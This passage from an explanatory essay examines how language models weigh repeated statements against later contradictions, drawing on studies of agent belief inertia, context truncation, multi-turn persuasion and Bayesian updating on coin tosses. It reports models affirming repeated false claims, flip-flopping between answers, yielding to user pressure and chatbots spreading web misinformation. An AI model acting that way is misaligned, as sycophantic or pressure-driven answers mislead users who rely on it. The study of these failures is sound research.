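The results are in decibans, which measure evidence as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. In the earlier museum calculation, a report that is right 80% of the time multiplied the odds by 4, which is 6 decibans. Positive numbers in the table mean that the evidence counted for more in first place than it did on average in the three later positions.

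| Model | Advantage of first place, in decibans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |

These effects are small. If Qwen3 without reasoning gave a probability of 50% with the evidence in a later position, putting the evidence first would raise that to 54%. For Claude Opus 5, the same change would lower it to about 48%. Position had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, came from a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to output a probability without writing any text.

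Reasoning reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban, both in Qwen3 and in a version trained to state accurate probabilities. Order may therefore matter less in reasoning models, but the recall scores of the reasoning models in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment showed no sign of this.

The list contained no rival evidence and no repetition, so little in it opposed the strong item. A contradiction that follows ten copies of a statement directly opposes them, and position could matter more there. Igoe and colleagues tested direct opposition separately by pairing a supporting result with a constructed refuting result of equal size. They compared the pair's effect with the sum of the two results' separate effects. The difference was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The two frontier models came fairly close to adding up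 conflicting evidence as a rational reader would. But Igoe and colleagues averaged over both orders of the pair, so this test doesn't show whether the later result counted for more.

### Observations that agents ignore

A contradiction can fail to change a model's answer even when it comes last and nothing in the prompt repeats the opposite claim. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied models acting as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agents act step by step and receive a description of the result after each action. In one example, an agent looking for a knife reads that there is one on the countertop, but reasons that it still needs to find one and keeps searching.

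Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation like this. To find out what the agent would say about the situation, they added a yes-or-no question to the text so far, such as whether a key was in a box, and compared the logits of the two answers. They subtracted the same difference measured without any history, because some questions invite a "yes" whatever the situation:

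$$A = y\left[(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{with history}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{without history}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, and $y$ is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A positive $A$ means the agent favours the true answer.

Before the action, $A$ was close to zero. After the action, but before the agent read the result, $A$ became strongly negative, so the agent had formed a wrong expectation. Reading the result raised $A$ only slightly and left it below zero. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. It appeared in agents trained on examples and in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions.

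Wang and colleagues chose the 100 cases because the agents had failed to use the observation, so the cases can't show how common belief inertia is, and a wrong answer after the observation was very likely. The more informative result is that the error was already present before the observation. It came from the agent's own expectation, whereas the opposing claim in the museum prompt comes from repeated text.

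When Wang and colleagues added a plain description of the true state of the room, $A$ became positive and the agents succeeded more often. The description partly repeated information already in the agent's observation, so the improvement could have come from the repetition or from the clearer wording, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Similarly, a contradiction in the museum prompt might fail to change the answer when it appears once in a deed of foundation, but succeed when another sentence states the year outright.

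Wang and colleagues also had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they observed, and revise a written summary of the situation. This helped a small Qwen2.5 model trained on examples much more than it helped DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received the procedure only as an instruction and already reasoned before each action. The Qwen model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, rose from 13.7% to 45.3%. DeepSeek's success rates rose by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points across the three simulations.

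## Long prompts and long conversations

A prompt gets longer as an agent records more steps, as a conversation gains messages, or when a statement is repeated. If the text is too long for the context window, the model may not receive the opening statements at all. Even when everything fits, the extra length alone can change the answer.

### How many copies fit

If a statement is 20 tokens long, about twice the length of the museum sentence, and the contradiction, question and answer need another 200 tokens, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens can hold 92 copies of the statement. A current window of a million tokens can hold 49,990. The longest prompts that Hu and colleagues used had 1,000 copies. At 20 tokens each, those would take up about ten times GPT-3's window but only 2% of a million tokens.

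Conversations fill the context window faster because the model's replies stay in it too. If every 20-token statement gets a 200-token reply, GPT-3's window is full after nine exchanges and a million-token window after about 4,500.

### When the text no longer fits

The software around the model determines what happens to a prompt that is too long. In the simplest case, it returns an error message, so the experimenter gets no answer but knows why.

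Many chat programs instead drop the oldest text. Suppose a prompt for a 2,048-token window has 60 copies of the statement (1,200 tokens), a contradicting passage of 1,000 tokens, and 48 tokens for the question and answer. That is 200 tokens too many, so the program drops ten copies and the model reads 50. If the contradicting passage is 2,000 tokens long, the program has to drop all 60. The model then answers 1954, and the contradiction seems to have outweighed the statements for 1931, although the model never read them. Software that cuts text from the end can produce the opposite mistake. If it removes the contradiction and keeps the question, the model may answer 1931 and seem to have held to the statements despite a contradiction it never read.

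Other programs replace old text with a summary. A summary of 60 identical sentences will probably mention the date once, which reduces $N$ from 60 to 1 without the experimenter knowing. If the summary also covers the contradiction, it may mention that the sources disagree, or it may give only one of the dates. If it gives only one, the conflict is gone before the model reads the question.

An experimenter can avoid these problems by counting the tokens in advance and saving the exact text that reaches the model.

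### Filler of equal length

The toy calculation for one attention head shows how much length could matter in a prompt that does fit. In that calculation, the contradiction gets 20 times as much attention as one copy, and the head's output moves the logits by up to 5 in either direction. Now add $F$ filler sentences that each get as much attention as one copy but favour neither year. The lead of 1931 over 1954 becomes

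$$5 \times \frac{N - 20}{N + F + 20}$$

| Prompt before the question | Logit lead of 1931 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy and the contradiction | −4.5 | 1% |
| One copy, 99 filler sentences and the contradiction | −0.8 | 31% |
| 100 copies and the contradiction | 3.3 | 97% |

Repetition accounts for 66 points, measured by comparing the two prompts of equal length. The difference between the first and last rows is 96 points, but 30 of those come from the extra text, which takes attention away from the contradiction and leaves the head with almost no preference.

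Filler sentences about when other museums opened match the form of the repeated statement, but they introduce other years that the model could copy. Filler without years avoids this, but then the prompt with copies contains many more years than the prompt with filler, so it would be sensible to run both. The single copy also needs to stay in one place in the filler, or be tested in several, because moving it changes its distance from the contradiction.

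In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models of the time did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and worse when it was in the middle. A single copy of a statement in the middle of the filler could therefore lose influence because of its position rather than its lack of repetition.

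Metales and colleagues found in their control that the effect of length also varies between models, so an experimenter would need to measure the effect of filler on each one.

### The same text split into turns

In a conversation, unlike a single long prompt, the text arrives in pieces, and the model responds to each piece before it sees the next. Big Medium quotes research by Philippe Laban and colleagues, who found that models often make assumptions in early turns, attempt a full solution too soon, and then rely on it too heavily. When they go wrong, they don't recover. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits questions over several turns to study when models keep an answer and when they change it.

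This would favour the opening statements in the museum case. If the model has to reply after the ten sentences supporting 1931, its reply probably mentions 1931 too, and the later contradiction then has to outweigh both the statements and the reply.

Presenting a message in a later turn can also make it more persuasive. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) set out to explain why models readily give in when a user challenges their answer in a later turn, but judge well between conflicting arguments when they see both at once. A contradiction may therefore have more influence as a user's objection than as the same words in a document. Results from conversations don't directly apply to single prompts, or vice versa.

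### Ten rounds of discussion

The 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs that Bouleimen and colleagues cited comes from a study of this kind, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with more text, and then asked the question again.

In the debates, two models from different companies took opposing sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion tests, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with a particular technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. Both experiments used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, with three runs for each pair of models. In separate tests, models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, or researched those figures online, before answering 51 political survey questions.

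Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements. They measured actions by giving it a task and a set of tools, where each choice implies a position. For example, a supporter of veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action reflected. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of giving facts.

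| Model | Stated beliefs after debate | Actions after debate | Stated beliefs after persuasion | Stated beliefs after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 6.7 |

The figures for GPT-5 are large, but they concern contested questions and don't measure how easily it would abandon a factual answer. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which one model had complied and the other had refused, and moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. A reasonable person might also change position on a dilemma after ten rounds of argument.

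It doesn't tell us much about repetition either, because a debater adds new arguments in each round while restating the same position, and the text keeps getting longer. The choice of technique made a moderate difference to GPT-5, whose stated beliefs changed in 60.8% of cases with the weakest of the five and 72.7% with the strongest. But this doesn't show how much any sustained pressure would have changed them. Two conditions missing from the main results would help: a persuader who repeats one sentence for ten rounds, and a partner who talks about something else for ten rounds.

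Stated beliefs changed mostly early in the conversations, while actions kept changing as the rounds went on. Testing what an agent says after two rounds could therefore miss later changes in what it does, such as booking, buying or deleting things.

The reading tests come closer to isolating length. Geng and colleagues gave models excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer excerpts from conservative texts generally changed more answers. With progressive texts, any change usually came early, and further reading added little. This difference suggests that length alone didn't cause the changes, but the models mostly gave progressive answers to begin with, so progressive texts had fewer answers to change.

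Some of GPT-5's changed answers did not move toward the views in the text it had read. After reading, 13.5% of its answers were different, but the share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Many of the changes must have cancelled out, and some may be ordinary variation between runs. Asking the survey questions twice with no reading in between would measure that variation.

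Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which sentences caused the changes in belief. For each survey topic, they replaced the most closely related sentences in the text with a placeholder. Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 90% of cases after reading the original conservative texts, and also in 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. That may be right, but an 80,000-word text has roughly 4,000 sentences, so about 95% of it would remain. Much of the remaining text presumably expressed the same outlook in other words, which would be a looser form of repetition than ten identical sentences.

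Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the 80,000 words, but the experiment only put the words in the context window and didn't change the model's weights.

### One false statement, fifty times

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona came much closer to testing pure repetition in a study published in *Scientific Reports*. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to claims that take some knowledge to reject, and sent each one 50 times in a row within a single conversation. Each of the seven models gave 5,000 replies. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the false statement.

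GPT-3.5 affirmed the statements in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the other five models in less than 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.08%, or four replies out of 5,000.

GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time, a trend the average doesn't show. In some conversations it rejected the statement at first, later agreed, and then went back and forth, which the researchers call reverberation. A test could therefore record either answer, depending on when it stopped.

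ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) adds that the model received the complete conversation at every turn, so dropped text is unlikely to explain the trend. The model's own replies are a more serious complication. By the fiftieth turn, the conversation contains 49 earlier copies of the false statement and 49 replies to them. In most conversations the model rejected the statement in those replies, so it had also read the correction dozens of times. Once it had agreed, however, the conversation also included its own agreement. The 15 points therefore measure the combined effect of the copies, the replies and the length.

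None of the three experiments that Hedrih describes includes a control conversation in which the false statement appears once, after 49 unrelated exchanges. This control matters more than usual here because the annotators counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but contained other significant false information. A model that simply makes more mistakes in long conversations would then seem to accept the repeated statement more often.

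Knowledge from training seems to have offered some protection. The researchers judged how obscure each statement was by its number of Google results. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models affirmed them about 1.4 times as often as the others.

In another experiment, the researchers started a new conversation with each model and showed it the replies in which it had affirmed a false statement. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs. According to Inc. Russia, Llama-3-70B corrected 96% and GPT-3.5 only 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four such replies, too few to support a conclusion. So for five of the models, the error depended almost entirely on the conversation that had produced it.

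All seven models are now old. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, told Kelley in *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that the work had spanned three years and that the problem remained. But the rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by a factor of about 150, so they are a poor basis for predicting what a current model would do.

### Repetition and new arguments

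The Arizona researchers also ran conversations of 33 messages that escalated from mild disagreement to insults and occasionally repeated the false statement. Most models agreed with the statement less often than under plain repetition. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-3.5's agreement rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were at 0.1%. The shorter length of these conversations doesn't easily explain GPT-3.5's drop, because 2.6% is slightly below its rate on the first message of the repetition experiment.

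DeepSeek-R1's affirmation rate rose instead, from 1% to 22.2%. But many of its replies were sarcastic, so some of those affirmations were probably meant to mock the user. ScholarPeer notes that the annotators agreed with each other less about this model than about any other.

An older study found that arguments worked better than repetition. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, built a set of questions called Farm and tested five models, including ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, on those each could answer correctly. Each conversation began with a false statement without an argument, such as that Noah was the person swallowed by a whale in the Bible. Up to three more messages followed. In the repetition condition, these only repeated the statement after the words "I believe". In the other conditions, they added an invented argument based on logic, the speaker's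 credentials or emotion.

After each message, Xu and colleagues asked the question again and left this exchange out of the conversation history. They did this because the models often agreed politely with the user but still answered the question correctly. The Arizona study judged the replies themselves, so some of its affirmations may be just polite agreement.

To measure the effect of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided the share of wrong answers after four messages by the share after one. The ratio was between 1.44 and 1.68 for ChatGPT, depending on the set of questions, and between 1.42 and 2.00 for GPT-4. They conclude that repetition is more effective than a single message. But a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a wrong answer, and that answer counted for all later turns, so the share could never fall.

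Suppose each message had an independent 10% chance of producing a wrong answer, with no added effect from the earlier ones. After four messages, the share would be

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$$

The ratio would be 3.4 even though repetition had not made the model more vulnerable. The ratios in the study are much lower, partly because some questions were easy to get wrong and dropped out after the first message. At the highest ratio, 2.00, the three repetitions produced only as many wrong answers in total as the first statement had. Xu and colleagues would have needed to ask the question four times after a single statement to find out whether the repetitions had any effect.

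Ratios also make small effects look large. A rate that doubles from 4% is still only 8%. Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as nearly immune to repetition, even though its ratio is 2.00.

Five models and four sets of questions gave 20 comparisons between the strategies. Logical arguments produced the most wrong answers in 15, appeals to credentials in the other five, and repetition alone in none. Every argument also ended by restating the false claim, so the extra effect beyond that of repetition came from the arguments themselves or from the longer messages.

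The two studies' results on arguments may differ because the studies used the word for different things. Farm's messages offered invented evidence about the particular question, such as a finding from marine paleontology, while the Arizona messages expressed increasingly strong disagreement. A model that can't tell a finding is invented has some reason to change its answer after reading it, but it has no reason to change its answer after reading an insult.

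*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that sustained argument can have a large effect. A*STAR, the Singapore research agency, reports that three turns of misleading persuasion cut GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions from 55.85% to 27.32%. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on examples of both misleading persuasion and valid correction. Its accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and it still accepted valid corrections. A model for the museum prompt would likewise need both examples in which the later passage is right and examples in which it is wrong.

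A single further mention of a claim by the user can also affect a model's answer. Stuff (2026) describes a study in which models wrote statements about films and books, some of them false, and then checked them in a separate conversation. The researchers then brought up the false statements as if they were true, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that a follow-up nudge increased agreement by 28%. The nudge both repeats the claim and hints at what the user would like to hear, and the two occur together in most conversations.

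### Chatbots in everyday use

People who ask a chatbot about the news rarely repeat a claim 50 times themselves. But the chatbot may search the web and find the claim on many sites, so the claim can still be repeated within the prompt.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims in circulation. The Decoder reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%. Much of the overall increase therefore comes from chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

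The Decoder links the change to live web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the chatbots drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitate them. If several such sites carry the same story, the search results may contain near-copies of a single false report.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing fact-checks of them. Several models gave misinformation both times. This would be persistence against later evidence only if the chatbot's search had added the fact-check to its prompt, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether it had.

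Audits like these can't separate three ways in which a widely copied claim might affect an answer. The model may have learned the claim in training, where it also appeared many times. Many copies online may make the search more likely to return the claim, and one copy in the prompt might then be enough to affect the answer. Or the search may return several copies, and their number may outweigh a correction in the same prompt. The museum experiment measures only the last effect. Training is a less likely source for very recent news, since the claim may be newer than the model, but the other two possibilities remain.

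The product around the model also makes a difference. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how models respond to conspiratorial thinking over 20-turn conversations, compares chat products with programming interfaces and notes that researchers almost never test models through the products. The Arizona study, for instance, used the interfaces and sent the full history every time, whereas a chat product may search, summarise old messages or add stored facts about the user.

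An auditor with access to the search results could run a better test by saving the pages the chatbot retrieved and putting them into a fresh prompt with search turned off. They could then replace all but one of the copies with unrelated pages of the same length, keep the correction where it was, and ask the question again. If the false answer became less common, the extra copies had contributed to it. If it stayed as common, a single copy or the model's training would be the more likely cause.

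## How much new evidence it takes to move a prompted answer

Two models may both answer 1931 after reading ten copies of the museum sentence, yet one might switch to 1954 after a single contrary report while the other needs five. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this kind of difference with coin tosses. They separate a belief's content (what the model predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations that prediction is worth). They didn't test repeated statements, but their method provides a unit for measuring how firmly a prompt holds an answer.

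### The coin task

A coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads. Suppose an ideal observer begins by treating every possible value of it as equally likely. If $k$ of the first $n$ tosses are heads, the observer's probability that the following one will be heads too is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both predict a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. One more head raises that prediction to 60% after two tosses but only to 51% after 40. The current prediction therefore doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

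To find out, Li and colleagues give a model some information about the coin, add $m$ new tosses and ask for a prediction. They vary the proportion of heads in the old information, $\pi$, and in the new tosses, $\kappa$, and fit a line:

$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

The slope $a$ measures how much of the old belief remains, $S$ measures the effect of the new tosses, and $c$ is a constant. The weight is

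$$w = m \times \frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the denominator of the prediction is $64 + 16 + 2 = 82$. So $a = 64/82$, $S = 16/82$, and $w = 16 \times 64/16 = 64$, the number of old tosses. If a model pulls all its predictions towards 50%, the slopes $a$ and $S$ shrink by the same factor and $w$ stays the same.

Giving the old tosses the wrong weight can change a prediction considerably. Suppose 75% of the 64 old tosses were heads, but only 25% of the 16 new ones were. The ideal observer gives heads a probability of 65%. An observer who treated the old tosses as only 20 observations would give 53%, and one who treated them as 151 would give 70%.

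### Four kinds of text and two ways to read the answer

Li and colleagues describe the coin in four ways.

| Text in the prompt | Example | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The outcomes of 64 tosses, in order | 64 |
| Summary | 48 heads and 16 tails in 64 tosses | 64 |
| Told rate | A source puts the probability of heads at 0.75 | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | Treat the probability of heads as exactly 0.75 | Infinite |

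When the prompt tells the model how often a coin lands heads, it also says that the source's past reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time gives a rate of 75%, and that any rate is equally likely if the source is wrong. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the source is right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the ideal observer's predicted chance of heads falls from 74% to 28%. Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally, only Qwen3-32B both discounted an unreliable source from the start and moved away from its claim once the tosses contradicted it.

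The researchers also measured each belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to heads as the next item in the sequence. The estimate is its answer to a question, either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss. An ideal observer's responses would all imply the same probability.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, relied on different information depending on the question. When it continued a record of 64 tosses, its predictions followed the proportion of heads in the record with a slope of 0.74 and the rate stated in the prompt with a slope of only 0.01. When it estimated the number of heads in 100 tosses, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate. This may partly explain why *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models tend to disregard a stated bias and follow the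 tosses in the prompt, since that study measured predictions of the next toss, where a statement has little effect.

### What 64 tosses are worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The table shows how much weight 64 earlier tosses had in the models' estimates of the probability of heads on the next toss, after 16 new tosses were added.

| Model | Record of 64 | Summary of 64 |
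|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Most of the weights are well below 64, so these models gave the new tosses too much influence. When the question was about the next 100 tosses instead, the summary's weight rose to 151 in Qwen3.8-27B and fell to 9 in Qwen3.5-397B. Across both questions, the 64 tosses had weights of 20 to 53 when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Larger models were no more accurate, since the weights missed 64 by an average factor of 2.1 in the models up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

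Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. After a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses. Its weight of 100 on that question therefore averages answers that ignored the new evidence with answers that used it. An average over answers about the museum would also mix different answers, since each one gives either 1931 or 1954.

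The question had an even larger effect on how much weight models gave a rate they were told. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next 100 tosses, new tosses didn't measurably move its answer away from the told rate. When it predicted only the next toss, the told rate carried as much weight as 54 observations. In the other five models that Li and colleagues ran themselves, changing the question cut the told rate's weight by factors of 3 to 29.

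The rate Llama was told may not be the main reason its answer stayed still. When it was given only the new tosses, its estimate for 100 tosses moved as little as if it had already seen 887 earlier ones. Much of the resistance seems to come from the question itself. An experimenter who asks when the museum opened could have the same problem, so it would be sensible to ask in several ways and include a prompt without the repeated statements.

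The layout of the new evidence also affects its influence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuation followed 16 new tosses with a slope of 0.36 when they had their own line under a new heading, but with a slope of zero when the same tosses continued the record's line. An ideal observer's slope would be 0.20 in both cases. A contradiction in the same paragraph as the repeated statements might likewise have less influence than one under its own heading.

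Dividing the old evidence had mixed effects. Putting the 64 tosses in eight labelled sessions instead of one raised their weight from 11 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, but cut it from 28 to 9 in Qwen3.8-27B and from about 4 to zero in Qwen3-8B. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that splitting a text into four records increased its influence in every model they tested, and that merging four records into one reduced it by 9 to 32 percentage points. The results may differ because Li and colleagues added new tosses afterwards. With eight sessions in the prompt, a model may treat the latest one as current, and Qwen3-8B's continuation did follow the new tosses almost exactly.

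### Writing the counts first

The weights became much more accurate when three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, these models gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 and a summary a weight of 16 to 107. With reasoning, they gave both a weight of 58 to 67. In their reasoning, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

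The models had trouble counting the tosses. After a record of 64 tosses and the new ones, the answer matched the true totals in only 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's written counts led to a different answer from the true counts, and its answer matched its own counts in 179 of them. Counting also took many tokens, with a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 per answer, depending on the model.

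Two of the three commercial models in the study were about as accurate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, mostly without reasoning, gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave them a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, gave them a weight of 67 to 72 as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary.

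These three models gave a rate they were told a weight of only 0.7 to 2.1, so a few tosses were enough to displace it. They may not abandon a claim about the museum as easily, because the new evidence in this experiment was always coin tosses, which are direct observations. In the museum prompt, one statement contradicts another, and the model has nothing to count except the statements themselves.

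### Holding an answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models work out a prediction again from the text they attend to each time they answer, rather than keeping track of how much evidence is behind it. On this account, the weight depends on what the model recovers from the text each time. This would explain why the same 64 tosses have different weights when presented in different forms, and why the question changes the weight.

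They tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 tosses of a record from all the text after the record. The model still processed the whole record as usual, so the later tosses could have carried forward a running count. If they had, the weight should have stayed high. Instead it fell from 14.4 to 4.2, close to the 6.6 of an ordinary record of 16 tosses. The effect of the record on the current prediction fell by a similar proportion, so the test doesn't rule out a separate store of weight that the model can use only when it also sees the tosses.

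In another test, the researchers changed the prediction without adding text. They added a vector to the model's internal activations at the end of a record, which shifted its prediction as if the record had contained more or fewer heads. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed at least three-quarters of this shift, while ordinary records kept over 40% of their effect. A passage about a library with as many tokens as the new tosses left the shift in place, so the contrary evidence removed it rather than the added distance.

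In Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, the strongest versions of the artificial shift kept 40% of their effect after the new tosses, compared with 29% for an ordinary record. Three-quarters of this model's layers pass along a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, so the model may be able to keep a belief without referring back to them. But it is the only model tested with this design, and its other differences from the smaller models could also explain the result.

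The results with reasoning fit the rereading account, because written counts give the model exact numbers to reread. They would also fit almost any other account, since a model that adds up the tosses correctly will get the right weight. Li and colleagues made seven predictions before testing the three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Of the 21 comparisons, 14 could be evaluated, and 8 of those matched the predictions. The rereading account is therefore plausible for small models but not well established for large ones.

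### Other measurements against Bayes' rule

Several other studies have found that models give new information too much influence. Kawada and Kellis asked models questions such as $4 \times 28 + 15$ and offered an answer from a user or a calculator, which was sometimes wrong. They model the effect on the log odds between the offered answer and another one as

$$\text{log odds after} = \lambda \times \text{log odds before} + \varphi$$

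Here $\varphi$ is the effect of the message and $\lambda$ is the weight of the model's earlier opinion. Under Bayes' rule, $\lambda = 1$. In nine models, $\lambda$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic. If $\lambda$ were 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 9 to 1 would favour it by only 2.4 to 1 before counting the effect of the message.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found overreaction in models that chose batches of experiments, received the results and chose again. The models drew more from the new data than a rational agent would, which ruled out the alternative explanation that they were too attached to their prior knowledge.

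How much new evidence moves a model's answer depends partly on whether the model can see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model chose an answer and then received advice from another model. When the prompt hid the original choice, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence much more than it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice had about the right effect. When the prompt showed the choice, the model became biased towards it. This fits the rereading account, since the model had made a choice in both versions but could reread it in only one.

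Studies also disagree about whether larger models update better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that changes in larger models' probabilities correlated more closely with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. Li and colleagues found no improvement with size. Both findings can be right, because a correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size. A model that always updated by half the correct amount would have a perfect correlation but give new evidence too little weight.

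*BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 coin tosses. Small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while larger models often became too confident. But the prompt asked for a prediction of the next toss with only two options. A model that treats this as a guess does best by always naming the likelier side, so a probability near 100% may reflect that strategy rather than its estimate of the coin's bias.

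The quality of the evidence also matters. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that models' confidence responded to true evidence much as Bayesian theory requires, but not to other kinds of evidence, which varied in reliability and relevance. Results from coin tosses, where every observation is accurate and relevant, may therefore overstate how well models update on ordinary documents.

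With real evidence, it is often unclear how far a model should move. Igoe and colleagues showed models up to 16 results from biology experiments. The results raised the odds that Qwen3 without reasoning gave to the true outcome by a factor of 2.7 (4.37 decibans), but raised Claude Opus 5's odds by a factor of only 1.4 (1.39 decibans). The smaller change could be either excessive caution or better judgement, because there is no exact answer to compare it with.

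Models can also estimate numerically how firm a described belief should be. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model turned descriptions of a coin into Beta distributions, whose two parameters act like counts of heads and tails. It chose 5 and 5 for someone "quite confident" that the coin was fair, and 18 and 2 for someone "very certain" that it strongly favoured heads. This gives the two beliefs the weight of about 10 and 20 tosses. No one has compared such numbers with how far the same model's answers move when it reads new tosses.

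### Telling the model the rate several times

None of these studies repeated a told rate and then contradicted it, so applying their results to repeated statements requires inference. Under the rereading account, if a model recovers more weight when more text supports an answer, ten copies of a statement should be harder to displace than one. If it recovers only the rate and not the amount of support, extra copies should make no difference. Li and colleagues' summaries give some support to the second possibility. In the three smallest models, raising the stated number of tosses from 8 to 64 should have multiplied the weight by 8, but multiplied it by only 0.7 to 3.5. This result may not apply to repeated statements, because a larger number in a summary adds almost no text, while ten copies take up ten times as much as one.

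Kawada and Kellis's equation leads to a more specific prediction. Suppose the odds between 1931 and 1954 start out even, each copy of the 1931 statement has the effect $\varphi$, and one equally strong statement for 1954 follows. The lead of 1931 in log odds is then

$$\varphi\left(\lambda\,\frac{1-\lambda^N}{1-\lambda} - 1\right)$$

| Weight of the earlier opinion ($\lambda$) | One copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
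|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.80φ | −0.76φ | −0.75φ |
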